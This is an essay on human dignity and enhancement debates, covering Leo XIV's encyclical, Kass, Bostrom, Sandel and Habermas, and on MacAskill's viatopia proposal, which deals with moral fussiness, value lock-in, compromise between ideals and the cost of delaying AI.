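Leo XIV distinguishes four kinds of dignity. Moral dignity depends on how a person acts, social dignity on her living conditions and how others treat her, and existential dignity on how she sees her own worth. These three can rise and fall, but ontological dignity can't, because it belongs to every human being simply for existing and for having been "willed, created and loved by God". This is dignity as status, with a religious foundation. It covers small children, whom Kant's account seems to leave out. It also rules out Agar's post-persons, since no increase in intelligence could give anyone more of it. But someone who doesn't believe in God would need another reason to think that a person's worth doesn't depend on her abilities.

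The pope concludes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". Machines already surpass every human at chess, so he presumably means that nothing should replace human beings or come to matter more than they do. He accepts technology that relieves suffering and opens up new possibilities, provided that people keep their capacity for relationship and love. Some people whom Bostrom calls posthuman, such as a woman still vigorous at 170, could meet that condition as well as anyone, even though the pope rejects posthumanism.

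### Suffering, love and grace

Leo XIV argues that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them". Illness, rejection and bereavement can teach people compassion and bring others closer to them, and people who know their own weakness find it easier to see the dignity of others. He agrees that relieving suffering is right, but thinks that eliminating it would also extinguish love and desire, because nobody can love without being open to pain.

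Part of this argument is hard to deny. If a father's life went just as well when his daughter was ill, we would doubt that he loved her. But love may require only that her illness make his life worse, which Pearce's gradients of bliss would allow. The pope could answer that a man who felt better than any present-day parent while his daughter was dying would not have taken in what was happening. That seems right about a child's death, but love does not depend on pains like toothache, so the argument supports keeping grief much more strongly than it supports keeping suffering in general.

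The pope doesn't want people simply to stay as they are. He points out that Christians spoke of becoming "more than human" long before transhumanists did, and that they meant sharing in God's own life through God's gift of grace. Following Thomas Aquinas, he holds that nothing in created nature has the power to bring this about, because the distance between a finite being and God is infinite. If so, a mind ten times better than ours would be no nearer to God, and it would be a mistake to expect salvation from technology. But this gives a believer no reason to refuse the better mind for other purposes, just as the Church accepts spectacles although they don't save anyone.

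The pope's more practical worry, which people can share without believing in grace, is about self-sufficiency. Someone who never fell ill, forgot anything or needed help might lose the habit of accepting help, and perhaps of noticing when others needed it.

### Arguments that don't start from God

The physician and philosopher Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, offered several such arguments. In a 1997 essay against human cloning, he called repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", though he conceded, as Commonweal notes, that it is "not an argument" by itself. In remarks published by ISI, an American educational organization, he compared repugnance to pain, as a warning people should heed even though it sometimes misleads them.

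The comparison of repugnance to pain is a good one, but it also shows the limits of repugnance. A doctor whose patient is in pain looks for an injury, and sometimes there isn't one. In the 1970s people predicted that children conceived in a test tube would suffer severe psychological damage when they found out, and *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* notes that this proved entirely false. The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in *The stupidity of dignity* that Kass's council had become a forum for vague disquiet and used "dignity" as a label for it. That is fair criticism of anyone who stops at disgust, but Kass goes on to look for a harm that would justify it.

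Leon Kass objects to the attempt to abolish death. *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, published in First Things and adapted from a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in 2000, argues that mortality benefits each of us in four ways. It keeps life interesting; Kass doubts, for example, that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more games. It makes people serious because they know their time is short, whereas Homer's gods live forever and are rather frivolous. It deepens people's love of beautiful things that won't last. It also makes nobility possible, because only someone who can die can give their life for something. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus turns down a goddess's offer of immortality to go home to his mortal wife.

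These arguments are much stronger against a guaranteed eternity than against a very long life. Kass grants that the desire to understand and the best friendships may not need a deadline, and the two could fill many centuries. Some deadlines also have nothing to do with death, since a daughter is four years old for only one year, however long her father lives. People admire redwoods partly because they last. A woman who had stopped ageing could still drown while saving a stranger, and her sacrifice would be nobler than the same act is now because she would be giving up more.

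Kass has a better argument about children. If people stop dying, they will have to have fewer children, or the world will fill up. In a stable population of 8 billion where everyone lives to 80, there are 100 million births a year, and more than a fifth of people are under 18. If everyone lived to 1,000 instead, births would fall to 8 million a year, and the share of people under 18 to less than 2 per cent. Kass thinks the young bring hope and boldness into the world, while people who have seen everything stop being surprised or indignant. Enhanced minds might stay curious for longer than ours do. Even so, having hardly any children would be a loss, though mostly for society and for the children who are never born, and not for the dignity of the people who live on.

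The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more concerned with equality. Bostrom (2004) reports in *Transhumanism* that when a magazine asked Fukuyama which idea would pose the greatest threat to human welfare, he chose transhumanism. He thinks every human has an essential quality, which he calls "Factor X", that entitles them to a higher moral status than the rest of nature. If engineers alter that quality, people may lose their basis for treating one another as equals.

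Fukuyama's Factor X is hard to define. If it is a capacity such as reason, newborn babies lack it and a clever machine might have it. If it is a combination of human capacities, enhanced people who kept them all would still have it. If it is just membership of the species, appealing to it restates the claim that humans have a special status without explaining why. Fukuyama's worry doesn't depend on defining Factor X, though, because people might treat one another worse after large differences appeared between them, even without good reason.

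The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries that a girl who knows her parents chose her genes may feel less free to choose her own life, and that their choice may upset the symmetry between free and equal people. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* replies that she would have just as much choice as if chance had selected the same genes, and more if the genes made her healthier or more talented. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Habermas, because genes selected by chance don't reflect anyone's plans for her. Suppose two musicians select an embryo for perfect pitch, and their daughter would rather be a plumber. She can still become one, but she will know that her parents chose her genes in the hope of a different life, and that she could not object. Parents who start a child on the violin at age three do something similar, so the difference is one of degree.

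Habermas's argument applies most strongly to digital minds whose makers give them all their desires, such as those Shulman and Bostrom would design to support an agreement that protects humans. It doesn't apply to adults who enhance themselves.

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) objects to the attitude behind enhancement. He thinks advances in genetics have left people struggling to say what makes them uneasy. His explanation is that enhancement expresses a drive to mastery that overlooks how far our talents are gifts. Parents can't order the kind of child they want, and this teaches them to be open to what they didn't choose. Seeing talent as partly luck also encourages solidarity, because people who know they are lucky have a reason to help the unlucky. Sandel describes this appreciation of talents as gifts as partly religious but says it makes sense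 to unbelievers too.

His point about parents is persuasive, since most of us know someone who treats a child as a project. His point about solidarity is weaker. A boy whose parents bought him a gift for mathematics has done no more to earn it than a boy born with one, so he has the same reason to help others, though he may be less likely to see it.

Kass (2003), in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, argues that we can't use gratitude to decide which of nature's gifts to keep, because they include smallpox and Alzheimer's disease. He thinks Sandel needs a second sense of "given", in which a thing's nature is fixed and specified. On this view, turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanizing because of what a man is, and turning him into something more than a man might be too. Kass accepts that he must also show that the features he wants to protect, such as ageing and ordinary procreation,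 are good, so his view is less of an appeal to nature than it first appears.

The arguments differ both in what they assume and in how much they would forbid.

| Argument | Does it need a religious premise? | What it counts most strongly against |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological dignity and grace | Yes | Replacing humans, or looking to technology for salvation |
| Repugnance | No, but disgust has to be a fairly reliable guide | Nothing, until someone finds a reason behind the disgust |
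| Finitude | No, though Kass ends with Jewish teaching about handing life on | Abolishing death, more than lengthening life |
| Factor X | No, though the belief that God made humans in his image would supply the missing factor | Changes that would divide people into unequal kinds |
| Authorship of one's own life | No | Designing other people, but not changing oneself |
| Giftedness | No, though gratitude is easier to explain if there is a giver | Parents who treat children as products |

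### Whether posthumans would take dignity from humans

Bostrom thinks critics such as Fukuyama assume that the total amount of moral status is fixed, so that posthumans could gain it only if someone else lost it. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* argues that Western societies have already extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who aren't white, without taking it from anyone else. They could extend it to posthumans in the same way.

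This is a good answer about status itself, but some of the things status entitles people to are in limited supply. When women won the vote, each man's share of the electorate fell by about half. That was fair, and the men remained equal citizens. If digital minds outnumbered humans by 99 to 1, humans would keep their equal dignity but lose nearly all their influence over the law. In addition, the groups in Bostrom's examples asked only for equal treatment, whereas some posthumans might claim to rank higher.

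Others fear that posthumans would kill or enslave everyone else. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed treating human cloning and all inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity for this reason. Bostrom replies that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already gang up on the shortest 10 per cent, and that laws and institutions prevent this. He also expects a continuous range of modified people instead of two species. These are good points about modest enhancement, but they are less reassuring about beings who could defeat the police. Bostrom accepts that anyone who created such a being would first have to ensure that it was humane.

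Dignity as a quality raises separate questions, because a posthuman could have equal status and still be contemptible. Kass predicts that once humans have technical mastery of their own nature, they will end up like contented cows, and he tells doubters to read *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that the people in Huxley's novel aren't posthuman, because their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them, which is the opposite of enhancement. But Kass also worries that free people might reach a similar result one purchase at a time, as they follow fashion in cosmetic surgery. In *Dignity and Enhancement*, Bostrom concedes that people could use drugs to become so well adjusted that they lose their ideals, loves and hates. Neither writer has much evidence about how likely this is.

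Bostrom and Kass also disagree about whether a trait that comes from a pill can be dignified. Suppose three people stay calm in a crisis, one by temperament, one after years of effort and one because she takes the antidepressant Paxil. Bostrom thinks the third person's calm can be more truly her own than the first person's, if she chose the drug carefully and it fits her deepest wishes. It would do her no credit if she had only followed an advertisement, but refusing the drug out of mere conformity would be just as undignified. In his 2003 essay, Kass had argued that a woman who masters her fear by facing frightening things can understand how she changed, whereas a drug's effect simply happens to her and can make her fearless but not brave. Yet he has no objection to a drug that steadies a surgeon's hand, because the skill is still the surgeon's. By that test, many enhancements would be acceptable,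 including most that help people learn.

Humans might also lose dignity by becoming only the second most advanced species on the planet. Bostrom says that this would lower our rank, which is different from our dignity. He suggests, with some humour, that we might even gain dignity by belonging to a more illustrious club, all life on Earth. He admits that individuals at the top of their fields would lose any dignity that comes from being the best, as Lee Sedol apparently felt he had.

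Charles Rubin, a political scientist, argues in The New Atlantis (2008) that the transhumanist idea of dignity defeats itself. If dignity consists in overcoming what we are, he says, we have to despise what we are now, and our descendants would have to despise themselves too, since they would also have something to overcome. This is a problem for anyone who finds dignity only in self-improvement. Bostrom can avoid it because he locates dignity in what people already are as well as in what they could become.

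Bostrom takes his account of dignity as a quality from Kolnai, but Rubin adds, in a separate reply in The New Atlantis, that Kolnai would almost certainly have opposed transhumanism. Kolnai thought the core of indignity was a refusal to live with the gap between how things are and how they ought to be. Bostrom discusses this passage himself. He imagines people who can reshape their world at will, so that hardly any such gap remains, and suggests that they could keep their dignity by restraining themselves, for example by leaving a forest alone when they could replace it with anything they liked. So Bostrom also thinks a dignified life needs limits, but he expects people to choose them.

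### Whether limits are worth keeping

Leo XIV quotes the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who survived the Nazi camps and wrote that man invented the gas chambers of Auschwitz but also entered them upright, with a prayer on his lips. The pope also praises the founding of the International Committee of the Red Cross in 1863 as a humane response to war. These examples give us reason to honour how people responded to terrible conditions, but not to keep gas chambers or wars so that people can go on responding well.

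Other limits are part of what makes something valuable, so removing them would remove that value too. A friend who could be in a thousand places at once would give up nothing by spending the evening with you. If parents could specify everything about a child, they could never find out who she was.

One way to tell the two kinds of limit apart is to ask whether we would impose a limit on people who didn't have it. By this test, we should cure leukaemia, since nobody would give a girl the disease so that her brother could learn compassion, although many brothers have learned it that way. But we should keep grief, since if a mother were unable to grieve for her dead son, we might well want her to be able to, and she might want it herself.

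Ageing is a harder case. Imagine a people who live for a thousand years and have hardly any children. It would be monstrous to infect them with old age against their will. Still, some of them might look at their empty playgrounds and decide to make room, and we could understand why. That suggests that finitude can be worth choosing for the sake of others, but not that anyone has a duty to accept an early death when treatment is available. (For a people who live a thousand years, eighty would be early.)

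The encyclical leaves the boundary unclear. The pope warns against trying to transcend all limits, but if it is right to cure each disease as the means become available, it is hard to see at which disease people should stop. The best reading may be that he wants people to accept that they are finite and not to stake their happiness on escaping that, rather than to keep any particular limit. However many diseases they cure, they could still lose someone they love, fail at what matters to them and depend on others. His advice would be as sensible for posthumans as it is for humans.

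It also fits his examples of care, such as reading to a child and keeping an old person company, which don't require anyone to be in pain. The father in Bostrom's solved world who reads to his daughter at bedtime could do the same in the pope's future, and for the same reason, that he wants them to know each other.

### Spirit, relationships and the word "never"

Early reactions to the encyclical were mostly warm. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) quotes Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, who called it a landmark opportunity to think about what AI is for. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped present it at the Vatican, said that commercial and political pressures can conflict with doing the right thing, and that more people outside the industry should do what the pope had done. Both welcomed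 the pope's questions about purpose and power, but that does not amount to agreeing that humanity must never be surpassed. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the head of the Vatican's doctrinal office, addressed that point directly by contrasting the infinite dignity of every human being with the claim that humanity has passed its expiry date.

Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University was more critical. Revkin reports in *Facing Momentous Warnings, from AI to Climate, Find Meaning and Value* that Maynard rejects the encyclical's religious framework and thinks human exceptionalism may mean nothing to the universe. But Maynard agrees entirely that people find meaning in their relationships here and now. He says that if they hold on to that, it doesn't matter too much what becomes of humanity.

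This shows that someone can accept much of the pope's account of a good life without his theology. But Maynard's version doesn't support all the same conclusions, because a person who cares only about the present has no reason to object if machines peacefully replace humanity after her death. Scheffler's example of the cancer researcher also shows that many of the things people value now depend on there being someone to inherit them.

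The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski offers another secular defence of what makes humans distinctive. Sigmund Freud wrote in 1917 that science had wounded human vanity three times, by showing that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe, that humans descend from animals, and that the unconscious governs much of the mind. According to a column in Mint (2026), Safranski considers AI the fourth wound, because machines will outdo us at thinking. He believes that humans are distinctive because of their spirit (*Geist*), the inner life in which they suffer, hope and fear, and that they were wrong to base their special status on intelligence. He calls this "living spirit", and AI "dead spirit" that only plays back patterns people created. The danger, in his view, is that we will mistake AI for living spirit, like the man in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman* who falls in love with an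 automaton and goes mad.

The column objects that Safranski assumes machines can never become conscious, although nobody understands consciousness well enough to know. If a machine did become conscious, his own criterion would group it with humans. His view is therefore a strong argument against handing the world to machines, but only if those machines feel nothing. There is also something unstable about defending human worth by finding the next thing that only humans can do. A woman with severe dementia may have lost most of her intelligence and much of what Safranski calls spirit, but she still has her dignity as a status. The pope's account is more secure on this point because he doesn't base her worth on being better than a machine at anything.

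Partiality to humans could be a reason to want them to continue, without any claim that they are superior. But none of these arguments easily shows that humanity should never be surpassed. Just as Shiller's plan for a gentle extinction would fail if one community went on having children, a future in which humanity is never surpassed would fail if one community chose to surpass it. Preventing that for ever would require a worldwide authority with power over medicine, computing and reproduction, and the pope himself distrusts concentrated power. A more modest aim would be to ensure that people who want to go on living human lives always can, with enough land, political influence and legal protection to live beside neighbours who have chosen differently.

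## Viatopia: aiming for a good position instead of an end state

If people who want ordinary human lives could live safely beside neighbours who have chosen something else, nobody would have to settle yet which of them is right about the future. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks humanity should deliberately leave that question open. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes aiming for a viatopia, a temporary stage from which society would be well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, whatever those turn out to be. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

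### Between utopia and solving one problem at a time

Utopians work out what the ideal society is and aim for it. But from Plato's *Republic* onwards, ideal societies have tended to look dystopian to later readers, and MacAskill expects that any we design now would too. People who favour what Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" solve the most urgent problems one by one, without any view of where society should end up. MacAskill sees much merit in this, but he thinks it won't be enough if superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. People might have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to make wiser decisions.

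A commenter asked MacAskill when the two approaches would recommend different actions. For example, if energy were short, a piecemeal engineer might welcome a company that wanted to surround the Sun with solar collectors. But Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, suggests delaying large claims on space, because whoever took most of the Sun's energy first could permanently outgrow everyone else without using force.

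MacAskill bases his account of what a viatopia would contain on Rawls's "primary goods", things such as health and freedom of thought that rational people want whatever their other aims. He applies the idea to societies, whose primary goods would help them whatever future their people were aiming for. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction: people would reflect on their values and tend to be persuaded by better arguments, many different futures would stay possible, and the institutions protecting all this would be hard to overturn.

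He gives a more exact definition in a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), a reposting of the essay. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. An outcome includes a society's whole history, so the definition still works for someone who thinks a future imposed by a dictator could never be near-best.

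Taken literally, the definition covers a society with equal chances of the best future and of extinction, if extinction has a value of zero. But MacAskill's list includes very little risk of catastrophe, so the list is a better guide to what he has in mind.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier promoted the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats this as one possible form of viatopia. Another is Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose an ideal on others.

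In 2018 MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview he mentioned a million. By 2026 he thought superintelligence might greatly shorten the process. In *How long is the long reflection?*, published in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* in November 2026, Stefan Torges reports that people in the field take seriously the idea that it could last weeks or months. Torges thinks this confuses two kinds of reflection: learning (gaining more accurate beliefs), which AI could speed up enormously, and becoming (changing what one values), which it could speed up much less.

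Suppose an AI simulates a vengeful man's future and tells him that if he were a more whole person, he would see that his desire for revenge does him no good. He may believe the AI and still want revenge. According to Torges, the man's values would change only if he went through the experiences that changed them in the simulation. He could let the AI act for his wiser self, but there are many possible wiser selves, and he would have to choose between them using his current values. He would also have to live in the resulting world. Torges concludes that the length of the reflection is a choice. The reflection could be finished in months only if people handed nearly all of it to AI.

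This seems right about one person, but it raises a problem for a reflection that lasts 10,000 years. Unless people live far longer than they do now, the reflection would span about 400 generations, and nobody who started it would see it end. The conclusions might be as alien to us as those of our simulated selves. The slow version still has an advantage, because each generation lives with the conclusions reached so far and can object before the next step.

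### How one mistake could lose most of the value

The case for reflecting first is stronger if few possible futures come close to the best one, as MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, argues. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that if it does, the future will be only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing the risk would then add 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90 per cent), or 36 times as much. He admits that it is much less clear how anyone could improve the surviving future than how they could reduce the risk.

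In one of the essays, *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, bargaining has replaced war, and hardly any animals suffer. They argue that even this world might have lost most of the value it could have had. Its people might own digital minds, or give them so many votes that distinctively human values disappeared. They might ban the greatest goods available, as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs. Often no choice is safe according to every moral theory. For example, leaving most galaxies untouched would please some environmentalists, but people with other moral views would see it as wasting almost everything.

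MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, perhaps happiness, freedom, diversity, the treatment of digital minds and the use of space, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores ½ on all five would be worth 50 per cent of the maximum if value were the average of the scores, but only about 3 per cent if value is their product (½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½). A single low score can reduce the value just as much. In an example with six factors, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02.

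In the simplest version of the model, each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other scores are. With five factors, the average future is worth about 3 per cent of the maximum. About 1.5 per cent of futures are worth more than 24 per cent of the maximum, and only one in a thousand is worth more than 48 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the scores being independent, but a wise society might get most things right and a foolish one most things wrong. If the five scores were always equal, the average future would be worth about 17 per cent of the maximum instead of 3 per cent. This is a point in favour of viatopia, since it suggests that making a society wiser would raise many scores at once.

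It is also doubtful that every factor multiplies the others, as consciousness seems to. A galaxy of happy, free people who all liked the same music would have lost some value rather than almost all of it.

### Which theories are fussy

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral theory "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures reaches half the value of the best feasible one, and "easygoing" if a wide range does. They measure value by gambles, so the best future is more than twice as good as a common-sense utopia if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

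Much depends on whether a theory is bounded, meaning that it puts an upper limit on how much value there can be.

| How the theory counts value | What it takes to reach half the value of the best future | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, and twice as much of a good thing is twice as good | Most of the reachable universe, put to almost exactly the best use | Fussy |
| A limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same | Fussy |
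| A low limit on what humanity can add, with good and bad things counted separately | A future with almost nothing bad in it | Fussy |
| A low limit on what humanity can add, after subtracting the bad from the good | A large enough surplus of good over bad | Easygoing |

Total utilitarians hold a theory of the first kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so on a totalist view, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling the other galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because the best use of matter is probably far better than most other uses. Putting an upper limit on the value of the whole universe makes little difference, because the universe is so large, and probably contains so many other civilizations, that humanity's contribution would hardly bring the total any closer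 to the limit.

The third kind of theory is fussy for a different reason. Suppose one star system of common-sense utopia gets halfway to the limit on good, and bad things count in the same way. A civilization spread over all 10²² reachable stars could get very close to the limit on good. But if one part in 10²² of what it did was bad, that would equal a star system of misery, which would cancel half the value of everything else.

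Theories of the fourth kind avoid this but have a strange consequence. If happy galaxies exactly offset a million galaxies of misery, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the future mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore find such theories hard to believe and conclude that most plausible theories are fussy.

Their conclusion is narrower than it seems, because they consider only theories that can compare every pair of futures and give each a number. Many people believe that some futures are too different to rank. As MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, the conclusion also conflicts with a strong intuition, since hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a coin toss between something better and extinction. They answer that it can be wrong to gamble with other people's lives even if the gamble has the higher value. But many people wouldn't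 even hope for the coin toss, which suggests that they are easygoing and not just cautious.

Someone unsure which theory is true could average the values the theories give a future, weighted by how likely each theory is. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future on an unbounded theory and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. Someone who gives each theory a one-in-three chance would value the utopia at about 0.53, slightly more than the coin toss. This assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every theory. Under the two methods that MacAskill and Moorhouse find most plausible, the gap matters more on the unbounded theory, so that theory largely determines the result. The ranking of options can still differ between the two methods. In another example, an option that would very probably lead to a common-sense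 utopia ranks slightly above a riskier attempt at the best future under one method, but far below it under the other.

### Progress or drift

MacAskill hopes that a society with time to reflect would find the target, however small it is. This requires values to change for the better. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher argues that values have certainly changed. For a very long time, most societies held that slaves and women were morally inferior to property-owning men. Attitudes to torture and animal cruelty have shifted too. Values also vary between places. Buddhist communities tend to play down the individual self and righteous anger, whereas Western liberals embrace both.

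Danaher complains that people who study the future often predict enormous changes in technology and hardly any in values. He proposes "axiological futurism", a systematic study of the values that future civilizations might hold. Researchers could study either how values are likely to change or how they should. Believers in eternal moral truths have reason to be interested in the first question, because people's grasp of those truths changes. So do people who are certain that present values are correct, if only to protect them. Danaher wants to map the possibilities, such as a society that no longer cares about privacy, so that people can plan for them, though he doesn't expect precise forecasts. Good futures might turn out to be easier to reach than pessimists suppose, or the map might confirm their fears.

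Most people now would call the end of slavery progress, but every generation tends to approve of the values it grew up with. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote a description of people watching a sunset from a beach, where the line of light on the water seems to point straight at each of them. History can similarly seem to lead straight to us. The US government put intense pressure on the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, and in 1890 the Church's president reported a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They may well be right, but the pressure would have led them to the same opinion if they were wrong. Later approval is evidence that a change was an improvement only if people would not have approved of a change for the worse.

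The case of slavery provides better evidence. Slaves objected to it all along, and its defenders relied on falsehoods about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that many future wrongs won't have victims who can object. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise to resist. Engineers could design digital minds that never complain. People who never come into existence can't object to missing out on a happy life. Liberal values may also have spread because industrial economies rewarded them, in which case those values could fade once human labour is worth nothing.

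More reflection might also make people's views diverge. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who start at the same spot and walk in any direction. They are still close together after ten metres, but may not be after 100 miles. People today agree on health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty of both, a hedonist and someone who values knowledge will want very different things.

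### Locking values in, or buying time

People who fear that values will drift may be tempted to fix their own in place. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, also by MacAskill, explains how a brief hold on power could become permanent. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, then use those 20 years to gain another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The process might become irreversible long before anyone had the technology to rule for ever, even if nobody had planned it.

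He thinks people could use the same process to gain time to reflect. The country that led in AI might pause development for a month, which is much easier to agree to than a pause of several decades. By the end, its leaders might see that they needed another month, and then several more. Similarly, a convention could write a constitution that lasted only a year and use that year to negotiate a better one.

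MacAskill also suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. More recently, the countries that founded the satellite network Intelsat began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which took effect four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary.

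### Compromise between rival ideals

People may be able to share a future even if they never agree on which one is best. If only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely way to reach one is for some people to aim at what is best and compromise with everyone else. The compromise could involve moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less for something they care about more. A man who cares about animals and a woman who cares about poverty could both gain if he gave money to a charity that fights poverty and she stopped eating meat.

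The most ambitious trade of this kind would preserve the Earth and turn distant space into whatever has the most value. Pearce's island of recognizable lives in a universe of hedonium is one version, and Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to leave humans a small share of resources rests on similar reasoning. Even if people who love the Earth kept the entire Milky Way, totalists would get 99.999999995 per cent of the galaxies. People with easygoing values would also get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill credits the engineer Eric Drexler with a more general form of this argument, which is that AI could give everyone so much more of what they want that most people should care more about reaching that abundance than about increasing their share of it.

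Compromise achieves less between supporters of two fussy theories, since dividing the galaxies equally would give each side only about half of what it wanted. Hedonists and people who value knowledge could do better by filling every galaxy with blissful scholars, if each side thought this was 80 per cent as good as its own ideal. But with ten theories and no such common ground, an equal division would give each side only about a tenth of what it wanted.

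Some people would also object to what their neighbours did. Someone who thinks the only good outcome is to keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve can't be satisfied with the Earth alone. Anyone who gives great weight to suffering would refuse to let cruel people do as they liked in even one galaxy. Trade also encourages threats, because a ruler indifferent to suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless others gave up their galaxies. The Earth's inhabitants would worry about having to rely on the agreement for millions of years beside neighbours with billions of times their resources.

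### Openness, capture and delay

Viatopia is also less neutral between ideals than MacAskill's list of useful goods suggests. A monk under a vow of poverty would deny that material abundance helps with every goal. A believer certain of her faith may see no benefit in keeping other faiths available to her children. MacAskill could reply that viatopia is many people's second choice. If the believer has a one in twenty chance of seeing her faith prevail everywhere, she should probably prefer viatopia, where she can practise her faith and persuade others of it, to a world where another creed has won. This is a good argument for compromise, but it won't persuade people who expect their own ideal to prevail.

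Mathers asks why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than at describing a utopia. The comparison with the teenager doesn't fully answer him. Adults know that education helps because they have watched many teenagers grow up, but nobody has watched a civilization grow up. Some items on the list are easier to defend than others. We can see that extinction would rule out the best future without knowing what that future is, but it is much less obvious which institutions would let better arguments win. The computer engineer Wei Dai points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and thinks settling this might take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy.

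A few people could also take control of the process. One reader of Forethought's newsletter complained that MacAskill's "we" is ambiguous, since most people are unwilling or unable to have the discussion he wants. Mathers noticed that the viatopia essay doesn't mention concentrated power. MacAskill had discussed it in *How to Make the Future Better*, which recommends AI systems that refuse to help with coups, several suppliers of military AI, and oversight by more than one branch of government.

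These measures would help, but the pause itself could lead to capture. A government that keeps extending a pause to give people time to think looks much like one that keeps extending a state of emergency. The difference is who decides to extend it, so a pause should lapse unless people outside the government vote to renew it.

Reflection might also never finish. The essay *thinking (ever better) will continue* questions whether history could consist of a long reflection in which people largely solve ethics, then a period in which they carry out the results. Another of MacAskill's readers would welcome a viatopia "all the way down", in which people never treat any answer as final. That is fine if they act on their current best answers and keep the results reversible. But sending probes to another galaxy may be impossible to undo, so at some point they would have to act without a final answer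 or leave that galaxy alone.

The harm that delay would do to people now alive is harder to dismiss. About 5 million people die every month, so if AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-month delay would mean about 2.5 million preventable deaths. *Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that most people are content once they have met their main needs, and that advanced AI could easily keep them satisfied while society reflects. This reply assumes that the AI already exists, so it doesn't address the harm of delaying the AI itself. One commenter, Tristan Katz, thinks the priority should be to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe, and that writing about the good societies that might follow could give readers the wrong idea.

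The two kinds of delay have very different consequences. A woman with cancer loses nothing if humanity takes a thousand years to decide what to do with the Andromeda galaxy, but she may die if it waits a year to build the AI that could have cured her.
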